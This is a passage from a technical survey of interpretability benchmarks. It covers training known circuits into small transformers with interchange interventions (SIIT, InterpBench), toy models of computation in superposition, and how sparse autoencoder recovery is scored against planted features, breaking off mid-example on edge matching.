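Suppose a small transformer has to compute d = a + b + c. The graph we want to plant computes an intermediate variable, s = a + b, and then d = s + c. We assign s to one attention head. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source input. Then s is 3 and d is 6 on the base, while s is 9 and d is 15 on the source.

An interchange intervention on this head replaces its output on the base with its output on the source. The same swap in the graph gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the head carries s, the network should also output 12. If the head carries the complete sum, the network will output 15, and if the head has no effect on the output, the output will stay at 6.

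One pair of inputs isn't enough, though. A head that carries b + c, with a added later, also gives 12, as 1 + 11. Changing the source to (4, 5, 9) separates the two groupings, because this one now gives 15 while the other still gives 12. Training therefore uses many pairs, and the interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the graph's.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the measure with a network that computes "x₁ and x₂" from two hidden units:

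h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, which is correct on all four inputs. But when h₁ comes from the input (1, 0) and h₂ from (0, 1), the sum is only 0.95, so the network outputs "false" where the graph gives "true". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, for an accuracy of 81.25%.

One training step raised the accuracy to 100%, but h₁ still contained 0.05x₂. This term was too small to change any output, so it didn't lower the accuracy. A component can therefore mix variables even when the accuracy is 100%.

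### The three loss terms

IIT swaps only the components that the graph uses. In the addition example, a spare head could carry c to the output. Swapping the assigned head would still give 12, and the loss could be zero even though the graph has no role for the spare head. Geiger and colleagues proved that zero loss makes the graph a causal abstraction of the network. Gupta points out in a later retrospective that the proof leaves out interventions on unused components.

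Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which Gupta and colleagues developed to close this gap, adds a third term to the loss:

L = w₁ L_task + w₂ L_matched + w₃ L_unused

Each term measures the error against a target output. For the first pair of inputs above, the targets are:

| Term | What the network receives from the source | Target output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L_task | Nothing | 6 |
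| L_matched | The output of the head assigned to s | 12 |
| L_unused | The output of a spare component | 6 |

A spare head that carried c would change the last output to 3 + 6 = 9, which training would penalize. The third term still allows a spare component to add a constant, because swapping a constant for itself doesn't change the output.

### InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues used SIIT to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 implement Tracr programs. The last one implements a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had proposed for GPT-2 small, a language model. This circuit identifies which of two people named in a sentence is the recipient of something.

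For the Tracr programs, each layer of the compiled model corresponds to the same layer of the new one. The new models have up to four heads per layer, where Tracr usually needs one or two, so some heads have no role in the program. The main 16 models were trained until they reached 100% accuracy on validation data under both kinds of swap, which usually took one to eight hours on a single GPU. Their weights are much closer than Tracr's to those of an ordinary trained network. For frac_prevs, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ordinary weight distribution was 0.16 for the SIIT model and 6.87 for the Tracr model.

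The strictness term limited the effect of unused components under the interventions used in training. Swapping any one of them changed at most 9% of outputs in the main models, whereas many unused components had large effects after plain IIT. Training did not include replacing a component's output with its average. Doing this to one unused component also had little effect, but doing it to all of them at once cut accuracy to 63% on a program that only copies its input.

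Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing so many components can push a network's activations outside their normal range. But if a component's output is constant, it always equals its average, so replacing it with that average should do no harm, however many others are replaced. The drop therefore suggests that some unused components still vary and together affect the result, though training had replaced only one of them at a time.

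Setting unused components to zero had even larger effects. In a program that compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets, zeroing one unused component changed every output. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) shows how zeroing can distort the evaluation of circuits found on InterpBench by ACDC, a method that prunes connections with little effect on the output. Scores based on swapped activations ranked the worse of two equally large circuits higher in 8.4% of comparisons, while scores based on zeroed activations did so in 51.9%. InterpBench's labels are most dependable for swaps, which were used to train the circuits into the models.

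Gupta and colleagues left SAEs out of their evaluation because each model performs only one task, and they judged that it would have too few features to show superposition. InterpBench models therefore have known mechanisms but no demonstrated overlap between features. Later work has mostly used InterpBench to test methods on whole components. For example, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares three methods on 16 models by how many of the known connections they recover. Missed connections made up 72% to 81% of each method's errors, and false connections made up the rest.

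### Four tasks and one shared MLP

Gupta and colleagues suggested training many circuits into each model as a next step. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, tried this during MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. They had reviewed the InterpBench models that were public at the time and found that some tasks didn't work as intended, while other models had simply memorised the answers. They designed their own graphs for four tasks:

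- Decide whether a string of brackets is balanced.
- Decide whether it contains more opening than closing brackets.
- Remove consecutive duplicates from a string of letters, so that "a a b c c a" keeps its first a, b, first c and last a.
- Remove every letter that has appeared earlier in the string.

The bracket-balancing task splits into two checks. If an opening bracket counts as +1 and a closing bracket as −1, the running total must never fall below zero and must end at zero. A random string almost always fails, so a network could score about 99% by always answering "no". Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore built a dataset with many strings that fail only one check. This also makes the swaps more informative, because changing the result of one check is more likely to change the answer.

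They also changed how SIIT trains the network:

| Setting | Gupta and colleagues | Anders and Garriga-Alonso |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unused components swapped at each step | One | Each with probability 1/2 |
| Weight updates per batch | Three, one for each loss term | One, for the weighted sum |
| Adam's β₂ | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Weights for task, matched and unused terms | Mostly 1, 1 and 0.4 | 0.4, 1 and 0.4 |
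| Learning rate | 0.001 throughout | Falls from 0.001 to 0.0002 |

The first change deals with backup behaviour. Suppose two spare heads both copy the work of the assigned head, and a later MLP discards whichever of the three outputs differs from the other two. Swapping one spare head at a time would never reveal the copying. With the new sampling, a quarter of training steps swap both. The same kind of joint effect may explain InterpBench's drop to 63%.

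Gupta and colleagues had found that a single update per batch on one combined loss worked worse than three updates, and Anders and Garriga-Alonso saw the same with Adam's default settings. Training on the combined loss converged when they lowered β₂ from 0.999 to 0.9. Adam scales its steps using a running average of squared gradients, and this change shortened the average from roughly the last 1,000 steps to about ten. Gupta and colleagues adopted the combined loss, the new sampling and the lower β₂ for the 69 models they later added to InterpBench, where accuracy under matched swaps was typically 99.9% or higher.

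To combine tasks, Anders and Garriga-Alonso started each input with a token that identifies the task and assigned a spare attention head to read it. Each task kept its own attention heads, but several circuits shared an MLP. The combined graph stacks all the variables assigned to that MLP, so one swap replaces them all at once.

Training aimed for 100% accuracy on the task and under both kinds of swap. The validation set had 2,000 sequences for each circuit in a model. For some combinations of tasks, the matched target doesn't seem fully learnable. Bracket and letter tasks use the same token numbers, so 2 can mean an opening bracket or the letter a. The number 4 means c in a letter task but nothing in a bracket task. If a swap requires the bracket circuit to process a letter sequence, the graph replaces each 4 with a random bracket. The trained network receives only the 4, so it can't predict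 the target wherever the random choice affects the answer.

### Did the neurons become polysemantic?

Anders and Garriga-Alonso hoped that sharing an MLP would produce polysemantic neurons, but they say they didn't have time to check. They could have forced polysemanticity by assigning several variables to the same few neurons. They preferred to let it arise in training, which makes the models more natural but leaves open whether they have the polysemantic neurons they were built to have.

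Circuits trained into the same network may not share components. An MLP can carry two circuits and still use separate neurons for each. Four small tasks may also supply too few features for superposition, even in a narrow network.

The swaps between tasks also seem to work against sparsity. Suppose the base is a bracket sequence and the source is a letter sequence. After the MLP swap, the target is the answer the bracket circuit would give with a value computed from the letters. The MLP can supply that value only if it computes the bracket variable on letter sequences too. Training therefore pushes the MLP to compute the variables of all its circuits on every input, even though each input has only one task. Unless those variables are usually zero, they will often be active together and interfere with each other if they share directions.

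A simple check for polysemantic neurons would be to swap single neurons and count how many affect more than one task. A rotation could also explain a positive result, so establishing superposition would require counting the features the MLP represents, comparing that count with the MLP's width, and measuring the overlaps between the feature directions.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso proposed training SAEs on these models to see whether latents correspond to the planted computations, and whether each computation gets one latent or several. They also asked how many tasks one MLP can hold, and whether features and tasks match one to one. As of late 2026, no one appears to have published work that trains SAEs or transcoders on these models or on InterpBench.

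### The component is known, but the direction isn't

Anders and Garriga-Alonso point out a problem with their own proposal. If an SAE fails to find the expected latents, the SAE may be at fault, or SIIT may not have planted them. This is because SIIT swaps whole heads and MLPs, so its labels apply only to those whole components.

Suppose an MLP represents a variable p by writing p·u to the residual stream, for some direction u. If it writes p·u′ instead, and later layers read along u′, every swap gives the same output as before. Both networks have the same loss, so the loss can't determine which direction is correct. It also can't determine whether the MLP encodes p as a single number or as several features, which is the same ambiguity as in the compressed sort_unique model.

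Sharing an MLP makes the labels even less precise. Let p and q be yes-or-no variables from two circuits in the same MLP. Every swap replaces both, so no loss term requires the network to store them separately. The network could use one direction for p and one for q, or a separate direction for each of the four combinations of their values. Either network could pass every test. An SAE with four latents would be correct for the second network, but a score based on the graph would treat two as the correct number.

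None of this matters for a method that selects whole heads and MLPs. To score an SAE or a transcoder, though, researchers would first have to find the variables within each component. They could use distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace where swapping activations between inputs has the effect that the graph predicts. *MIB*, a benchmark that uses language models, reports that DAS was the best method for locating such variables, while SAE latents did no better than neurons. In a planted model, the DAS subspace could serve as the missing part of the answer key. That part would be measured rather than fixed in advance, and researchers would need to check on new inputs that the swaps still have the predicted effect.

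Gupta and colleagues suggest applying SIIT to subspaces instead of whole heads, which would fix where each variable is stored. The obvious way to do this is to give each variable its own block of coordinates, but separate blocks are perpendicular, so the variables would have known directions without being in superposition. To get known directions and superposition together, a designer would have to choose overlapping directions in advance and train the network to work despite the interference.

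In the retrospective, Gupta says that superposition would have to be added artificially and doubts that the approach scales. With n components or variables there are 2ⁿ sets to swap, which is more than a million for n = 20. The number of sets is a serious obstacle to certifying a large model, but it matters less for testing SAEs, because a single narrow layer can hold more features than dimensions, and training can sample the sets at random, as Anders and Garriga-Alonso did.

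## When does a toy network compute more functions than it has neurons?

Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained several circuits into one MLP but didn't check whether the circuits share neurons. The question is easier to answer in networks with a single hidden layer, where researchers can count the functions and neurons and read every weight. Even so, one of the best-known examples turned out not to have the superposition its designers thought they had found.

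### Storing features and computing with them

The two-feature example in the first section stored f₁ and f₂ in the single number h = f₁ − f₂ and read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This saves a dimension but no neurons, because reading back each feature takes its own ReLU. Computation in superposition does save neurons, because a layer of n neurons provides more than n nonlinear functions of its input. Only a linear map follows the layer, so every function has to be a weighted sum of the same n outputs.

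*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) develops the theory for yes-or-no features. It counts a function f as computed if some vector r satisfies |r·a(x) − f(x)| < ε on every allowed input x, where a(x) is the vector of neuron outputs. This test is stricter than requiring only that a plane separate the inputs where f is true from those where it is false. Separation alone allows the gap between the two groups to be arbitrarily thin, and two features can each be separable in this way even when no additional MLP layer can make their AND separable.

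### Every AND from a random code

Hänni and colleagues' main task is Universal-AND. The network receives m yes-or-no inputs, of which at most s are active at a time, and must compute the AND of every pair. A single neuron can compute the AND of one pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs, so this approach needs 4,950 neurons.

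Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to each input at random, with a small probability p. Every connection has a weight of 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1. A neuron therefore outputs the number of active inputs it is connected to, minus one, or 0 if none are active. The neurons connected to an input form its codeword. To read the AND of two inputs, one averages the outputs of the neurons that belong to both codewords.

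Suppose there are 1,000 neurons, p is 0.1 and exactly three of the 100 inputs are active. Each neuron then connects to about ten inputs and serves about 50 pairs, and each pair has about ten neurons in common. The expected readings are:

| Active inputs in the pair | Other active inputs | Expected reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 1 | 1 + p = 1.1 |
| One | 2 | 2p = 0.2 |
| Neither | 3 | about 3p² = 0.03 |

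The errors come from neurons that also connect to other active inputs. If one input of the pair is active, a shared neuron misfires when it connects to one of the two other active inputs, which happens with probability p for each. If neither is active, the neuron misfires only if it connects to two other active inputs at once, which is much rarer. Readings vary around these averages because each one averages only about ten neurons. For the middle row the typical variation is about 0.13, so a threshold halfway between the first two rows would get most cases right.

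Lowering p reduces the error but also leaves fewer neurons for each pair, about dp² in a layer of d neurons. Hänni and colleagues set p to (log m)²/√d, which leaves about (log m)⁴ neurons per pair, while the average error shrinks roughly as 1/√d. Their results for larger tasks build on the same code. Up to log factors, the required widths are:

| Task | Neurons |
| --- | --- |
| All pairwise ANDs, one coordinate per input | 1/ε² |
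| All pairwise ANDs, inputs already in superposition | √m/ε² |
| A deep circuit with m gates per layer | m^(2/3) s² |

The paper's abstract gives m^(2/3) for the second task too, but the theorem gives the smaller √m. The deep circuits need extra layers to clean up the accumulated error after each step.

These results are about very large networks. The log factor in the first row is raised to the eighth power, and Shi and colleagues calculate that it is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million inputs. Taken literally with ε = 0.1, the bound would therefore allow more neurons than there are pairs. The example with 1,000 neurons shows that the idea can also work at small sizes, but without a guarantee for every pair and every input.

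They also prove that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights already makes every pairwise AND readable. A probe or an SAE latent that tracks "A and B" therefore doesn't show that the network uses this function or that anyone planted it.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies a more demanding problem than Universal-AND, which is a single fixed task. It considers families of tasks in which each task has its own list of m′ ANDs. An architecture must be able to compute any task in the family, so its weights must specify the list, which takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits. A layer of width n has about n² weights, so at a fixed depth and precision, n must grow at least about as fast as √m′. Storing the m′ results, by contrast, takes only about log m′ dimensions.

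### Whole networks inside a larger one

Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel's *Circuits in Superposition* (Apollo Research, 2024) extends the idea from single gates to whole networks. It places T small networks inside a large one and assumes that only k of them receive a nonzero input at a time. Each small network gets a random subspace of the large residual stream. Each of its neurons is copied onto about log M of the M neurons in a large layer, and the readout averages these copies. If another active network uses one of the same neurons, it usually spoils only one copy in the average.

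Suppose the large network has a residual stream of D dimensions, and each small network has d dimensions and m neurons per layer. Then about MD/(kmd) small networks fit, up to log factors, compared with M/m if they don't share neurons. The number of weights sets this limit, so although a network can hold more features than it has dimensions, it can't hold more separate operations than it has parameters. Bushnaq and Mendel suggested building a more sophisticated Tracr on this basis that would compile circuits directly into superposition.

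Their error calculation was wrong for networks with several layers, where the noise grows too fast. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, fixed this by controlling which neurons the circuits share. They give each circuit neuron S copies and let no two circuits overlap in more than one of these copies. They also reshuffle the assignment at every layer, so that the same circuits don't keep interfering with each other. Inactive circuits must ignore small inputs. With z circuits active at a time, the number that fit is about

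T = D²/(z²d²)

where D and d are now the layer widths of the large network and of each circuit. By contrast, the number of circuits whose variables a layer can merely store grows exponentially with D.

If D = 1,000 and d = 10, the network has room for 100 circuits that don't share neurons, and the formula gives 2,500 if two are active at a time. At this size, however, the sharing rule sets a lower limit. Each of a circuit's neurons has S copies in one block of D/d = 100 neurons. Those copies form S(S − 1)/2 pairs, and no two circuits may use the same pair, so at most 330 circuits fit when S = 6. *Rotations in Superposition* (2025), which tests the framework in code, also used six copies, because more would have broken the sharing rule.

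In the sequel's construction, active circuits leak a little signal into inactive ones, and this returns to the active circuits as noise one layer later. This noise is the largest error in the construction, but it first appears in the second layer, so toy experiments with one-layer networks miss it. In some one-layer models that Linsefors trained, circuits didn't settle on small sets of neurons until Linsefors added noise to the inputs to imitate a later layer. This evidence is preliminary.

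### The dense circuit that training finds

The constructions so far show what weights could do, but training may not find those weights. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network, usually with 1,000 neurons, on Universal-AND with 100 inputs, three of them active at a time. Each input had its own coordinate, so the inputs didn't overlap, but all 4,950 pairwise ANDs had to be readable from the hidden layer. (Newgas calls this "compressed computation" and reserves "computation in superposition" for cases where the inputs overlap too.) The loss was based on squared error, weighted so that three groups of pairs counted equally: those with neither, one or both inputs active. Without this weighting, pairs with neither input active would have dominated the loss.

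The network learned a binary code, but not a sparse one. Each neuron's input weights took one of two values, typically around 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. Class A has the positive weight for both inputs, and class C has the negative weight for both. Class B₁ has the positive weight only for the first input, and B₂ only for the second. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, their outputs are:

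| Class | v₁ = v₂ = 0 | Only v₁ = 1 | Only v₂ = 1 | v₁ = v₂ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B₁ | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is exactly the AND. Other active inputs add noise to each neuron, but the readout averages over all the neurons in each class. By these proportions, about 560 of the 1,000 neurons are in class A, 190 in each of the B classes and 60 in class C.

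Every neuron contributes to every AND, whereas the sparse code above used about ten neurons per pair. Newgas estimates that the variance of the dense readout falls as s²/d. With the sparse code it falls only as about s/√d, because so few neurons serve each pair. These rough estimates describe only how variance scales with d, so constant factors could give the sparse code the lower variance in a small layer. The network kept the dense circuit even when it had enough neurons to give each AND its own. When about ten inputs were active, it began to switch to cruder solutions, such as outputting 0.4(vᵢ + vⱼ) for each pair.

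Other combinations of the four classes give other functions of the pair, such as OR or XOR, from the same hidden layer. The network was trained to compute only some of the functions readable from its neurons, so an answer key can't simply list them all. This network also has only one hidden layer. If Linsefors and Bushnaq are right about noise in deeper networks, circuits there would have to use small sets of neurons, and the dense solution may not carry over.

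### Fifty neurons and one hundred ReLUs

Braun and colleagues (2025) built a small model to test parameter decomposition, a family of methods that split a network's weights into parts. The model has 100 inputs, each usually zero and otherwise drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix W_E embeds them in 1,000 dimensions. Fifty ReLU neurons read from this space and write back to it. A residual connection adds the embedded input to the neurons' output, and the transpose of W_E maps the sum to the model's output. The target for each input is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ).

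Without superposition, the network could give one neuron to each of 50 inputs and ignore the other 50. When its input is active, each ignored function has a mean squared error of ½∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/6. The average over all 100 functions is therefore 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained model had a lower loss, which Braun and colleagues took as evidence that it computed more than 50 ReLUs.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, which they first posted in 2025, traced the advantage to the residual connection. The 100 random directions in W_E aren't exactly perpendicular, so embedding the inputs and reading them back gives x − Mx instead of x, where

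M = I − W_EᵀW_E

The neurons have to supply ReLU(x) + Mx to reach the target, so the training task includes an unintended linear mixing of the inputs.

An additional term can make the task easier. With two inputs of unit variance, a single linear channel and the target (x₁, x₂), the channel can reproduce only one of two equally important directions, which leaves a squared error of 1. Changing the target to (x₁ + 0.3x₂, x₂ + 0.3x₁) scales the direction where x₁ and x₂ agree by 1.3 and the direction where they differ by 0.7. The channel can then carry the first direction and drop the second, which leaves an error of only 0.7², or 0.49.

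The trained network seems to do something similar with its 50 neurons, which read from and write to directions mostly in the subspace of M's top 50 eigenvectors. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer got below a loss of 0.083 on sparse inputs. A network trained with the mixing also went straight back to that loss when they fine-tuned it without the mixing. Random mixing matrices worked about as well as the one from the embedding, and making them larger lowered the loss, up to a standard deviation of about 0.03 per entry.

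Shi and colleagues point out that these curves come from single runs without reported seeds or error bars. Bhagat and colleagues also didn't fully explain the trained network. Their hand-built solution, based on M, had a similar loss pattern but didn't reach the same loss. Despite these gaps, I still think the original interpretation is unlikely, because a network that computed 100 ReLUs should keep its advantage when M is zero.

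The model had also looked convincing because it responded to all 100 inputs about equally, each at around 70% of the correct strength. One would also expect this from superposition, so an even response across features isn't enough to establish it.

### Why squared error doesn't reward sharing

Without the residual connection, the target is exactly ReLU(x), but a network trained on squared error then computes half the functions and ignores the rest. A smaller case shows why. With six inputs and four neurons, each input can have its own pair of neurons, because four neurons form six pairs. If the weights are 1 and only one input is active, at a value of 1, that input's two neurons output 1 and the other two output 0.

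The readout for a feature adds one third of the output of each of its own neurons and subtracts one sixth of the output of each of the other two. These weights are the pseudoinverse of the encoder, which is the linear readout with the least squared error here. When one feature is active, its readout is 2/3 instead of 1. The readout is 1/6 instead of 0 for each of the four features that share one neuron with it, and −1/3 for the remaining feature, which shares none.

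The table compares this scheme with one that gives each of four inputs its own neuron and ignores the other two. The totals cover all six inputs, with one active at a time.

| Scheme | Squared error | Fourth-power error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four features exact, two ignored | 2 | 2 |
| All six, pseudoinverse readout | 2 | 0.17 |
| All six, readout scaled up by 1.2 | 2.16 | 0.20 |

Sharing turns a few large errors into many small ones. The first two schemes have the same squared error, but the shared one has one-twelfth the fourth-power error. If we scale the readout up so that the active feature reads 0.8, sharing has a higher squared error than ignoring two features, but its fourth-power error is still far lower.

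No other weights would bring the squared error below 2. With four neurons and no biases, the six outputs all lie in a four-dimensional space, while the six targets are perpendicular and span six dimensions. Sharing neurons can therefore match the error from ignoring two features, but can't reduce it. Training on squared error doesn't favour sharing on such inputs, and in practice it produces networks that compute half the features well. Linsefors had suspected this loss in earlier experiments, because it doesn't penalise a network for embedding two circuits in the same neurons.

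The same argument shows that with 50 neurons and 100 inputs, no choice of weights gets the loss below 0.083 for the clean target when one input is active at a time. The argument doesn't cover inputs with several active features, but Bhagat and colleagues found that Braun and colleagues' model behaved much the same with exactly one active feature. A loss below 0.083 in that model was already a sign that something other than the 100 ReLUs was lowering it.

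### The fourth-power network

In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and trained on the average fourth power of the error. Heimersheim had worked on both earlier papers. Their network has 100 inputs, 50 ReLU neurons without biases and 100 outputs, and each input is active 2% of the time.

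This network handles all 100 features about equally well. The researchers measured how even the errors were by dividing the standard deviation of the 100 per-feature errors by their mean. The result was 0.999 for squared error, which is consistent with a network that handles half the features well and ignores the rest. For exponents from 2.5 to 8, it was between 0.028 and 0.046. So the exponent doesn't have to be 4 for the errors to be even, as long as it is above 2.

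These per-feature errors are measured only when the feature's own input is positive, so they leave out leakage into the outputs of inactive features. The training loss includes this leakage. A network that computes 50 features and ignores the rest has about 28 times the loss of the trained one.

Each input has large positive weights, about 0.34 on average, to between five and seven neurons, which form its codeword. Its weights to all the other neurons are slightly negative, about −0.02. The codewords are spread evenly, with each neuron belonging to 10 to 12 of them. When an input is positive, its codeword neurons fire and the ReLU sets the rest to zero. When it is negative, the signs flip, so the codeword neurons are silent and the others fire very weakly. This keeps the output near zero, as the target requires.

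The decoder, meaning the output weights, is nearly a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.996. Because codewords overlap little, it roughly reads each feature from the neurons that encode it. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the trained decoder with an exact scaled pseudoinverse, the loss rose by 15%. A network they trained with such a decoder from the start was only 5% worse than the unrestricted one.

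The output for an active feature is about 0.81 times its correct value, compared with 2/3 in the six-feature example. In both cases the shortfall is a compromise, because scaling up all outputs would bring the active feature closer to its target but also increase the leakage into the inactive ones.

The researchers used a swap test to check whether the decoder identifies a feature by which neurons are active (its codeword) rather than by how strongly they are active. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, they took the activations that one feature produces on its codeword neurons and put them on the other feature's codeword neurons. The largest output was always the second feature's. This is good evidence that the decoder uses the codewords, though the test only checks which output is largest, not whether its value is right.

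**The description by three numbers.** Let C be a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each feature. It has a 1 wherever the neuron belongs to the feature's codeword and a 0 elsewhere. The whole network is then approximately

W_in = aC + b(1 − C)

W_out = c W_in⁺

where W_in⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W_in. The number a is the weight inside the codewords, b is the weight outside them, and c scales the decoder. With these three numbers fitted to the trained network's codewords, the loss is 1.13 times that of the trained network. The table gives this result alongside the alternatives:

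| Network | Fourth-power loss, relative to the trained network |
| --- | --- |
| Three numbers, trained codewords | 1.13 |
| Three numbers, designed codewords with little overlap | 1.12 |
| Three numbers, random codewords | 1.90 |
| 50 features exact, constant offset for the rest | about 26 |
| 50 features exact, the rest ignored | about 28 |
| Random network | about 56 |

Besides the three numbers, the description needs the codewords, which are 100 lists of five to seven neurons. But the particular lists hardly matter, since designed codewords worked as well as the ones that training had found. To design them, the researchers gave every feature five neurons, used all neurons equally often and then swapped connections to reduce the overlaps.

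The remaining 13% comes from details that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim only partly understand. Weights within the codewords vary, and neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation. Giving each weight its own value while keeping the pseudoinverse decoder lowers the loss to 1.05 times that of the trained network.

The 100 features share 50 neurons in the hidden layer, but the inputs don't overlap because each has its own coordinate. The researchers got the same solution when they restored the random embedding in 1,000 dimensions, but the inputs aren't in superposition there either, since 100 features fit easily into 1,000 dimensions. They also tried an embedding in 50 dimensions, where the features have to share both input dimensions and neurons. The errors were still fairly even, with a ratio of 0.20, but the researchers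 didn't check whether the network uses the same codewords and decoder.

### A trained network that works like a Bloom filter

Around the same time, Gibson found a similar code in a network trained on a different task (*Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, 2026). The input is a weighted sum of vectors for a few tokens from a large vocabulary, and the network has to assign equal probability to these tokens and none to the rest, whatever their weights in the sum. It therefore has to detect which tokens are present, unlike the fourth-power network, which has to report how strong each input is. Gibson also used a different loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct distribution and the network's.

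A Bloom filter is a data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. It assigns each item a few positions in a list of bits and switches on the positions of every item in the set. An item counts as present if all its positions are on. Items in the set always count as present, but an item outside it sometimes does too, because other items have switched on all its positions.

In the trained network, each token's large input weights pick out a small set of neurons. The hidden layer approximately marks every neuron in at least one input token's set. The output for each token depends on how much of its set is marked. Gibson found that the output weights use exactly the same sets as the input weights. When the network gave probability to a wrong token, that token's whole set was marked, and tokens with one unmarked neuron in their set got much less probability.

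The pairs of neurons in the six-feature example can illustrate such an error. If the features on neurons 1 and 2 and on neurons 1 and 3 are both present, all three neurons are marked, so the feature on neurons 2 and 3 looks present too. Most inputs have almost no interference and a few produce a completely wrong feature, whereas the fourth-power network has a small error on every input. Overlap between the features that are present helps, because they then mark fewer neurons in total.

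Gibson concedes that the explanation doesn't account for how evenly the network divides the probability among the correct tokens. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that nearly the same features of the two networks remain unexplained, including the uneven weights within each set. Because two different tasks led to such similar codes, the fourth-power result is less likely to be a quirk of one loss function.

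### Establishing superposition before testing a method

Braun and colleagues' model was meant to be a test case, and it shows how an answer key can be wrong. If a researcher had used it to test a transcoder, with one latent for each of the 100 ReLUs as the correct answer, a transcoder that accurately described the mixing would have scored badly. The cleaned-up version with squared error has the opposite problem. Its 50 neurons compute one function each, but because it has 100 inputs, a researcher could assume that the functions must share neurons. A method that correctly found the 50 neurons would then appear to have missed half the features.

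A designer therefore needs to show that the network computes the functions before scoring any method on them. This means measuring the error for each feature, on a target without side terms, and comparing the errors with those of a network that computes only as many functions as it has neurons. Comparing the number of inputs with the number of neurons doesn't show this, and neither does a low total loss. The designer then needs interventions, such as the swap test, to show that the proposed code produces the output, because the theorem about random layers shows that readability isn't enough.

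The fourth-power network passes these checks, but its codewords come from training, so a researcher has to extract them from the weights before scoring anything. The designed version may make a better planted circuit because the designer chooses every codeword in advance, and its loss is only 12% higher. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use their trained network to test parameter decomposition and other interpretability methods.

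Both versions are still fairly easy tests. Each function depends on only one input, so there are no connections between features to recover, and a single layer doesn't produce the noise that Linsefors and Bushnaq expect from the second layer on.

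## How is recovery scored, and what have sparse autoencoders recovered?

To compare a learned circuit with a planted one, researchers first have to decide which latent stands for which feature. They use several matching rules, and the same learned circuit can fail under one and do well under another.

### Matching latents to features by direction

The most common comparison is the cosine similarity between a latent's decoder vector and a feature's direction. It is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Under best matching, each feature gets the score of its most similar latent, even if other features match the same latent. One-to-one matching uses each latent at most once, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity.

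Suppose two feature directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8. An SAE learns one latent halfway between them and another perpendicular to both. The halfway latent has a similarity of √0.9, or about 0.95, with each feature. Best matching gives an average of 0.95, as if the SAE had found both features. One-to-one matching gives 0.47, which is fairer because the SAE has merged them.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) use best matching and count a feature as recovered above a similarity of 0.8. A latent halfway between two features can pass this threshold for both if their similarity to each other is above 0.28. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, as in their test, a typical feature has about seven others that similar to it. The rule is therefore lenient, which makes the low recovery rates below more convincing.

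Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, use one-to-one matching for directions. For L latents with decoder vectors wⱼ and N features with directions dᵢ, all of unit length, they compute

MCC = (1/min(L, N)) Σ |wⱼ·dᵢ|, summed over the matched pairs

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) doesn't count unmatched features when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so an SAE of that size could have a perfect MCC and still miss three quarters of the features.

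The absolute value causes a different problem when features lie in opposed pairs. In the earlier example h = f₁ − f₂, either latent would count as a perfect match for either feature. A ReLU latent can add its direction but can't subtract it, so a score for such a model should keep the sign.

### Matching activity

A latent whose direction matches a feature's can still be active on the wrong inputs. Its precision (P) is the share of its activations that occur when the feature is present, and its recall (R) is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent is active. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R).

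In the two-feature example, the latent ReLU(f₁ − f₂) has a precision of 1 but a recall of 1 − p, because it misses the inputs that contain both features. For p = 0.1, its F1 score is about 0.95.

These scores also need a rule for matching latents to features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare each latent with the feature whose direction is closest to the latent's. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) instead uses the feature whose activity correlates best with the latent's. Both then average the scores over latents, so an SAE whose latents all tracked one feature could get a perfect F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso guard against this by also reporting how many different features the latents match.

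### Matching edges

Edges can also be scored by precision, the share of reported edges that are in the planted circuit, and recall, the share of planted edges that the method reports. Both scores depend on how the researcher treats a feature that the SAE has split into several latents.

Suppose the planted circuit has the edges A→C, B→C and C→D. The SAE finds latents a, b and d for A, B and D, but it splits C into c1 and c2. The method reports five edges:

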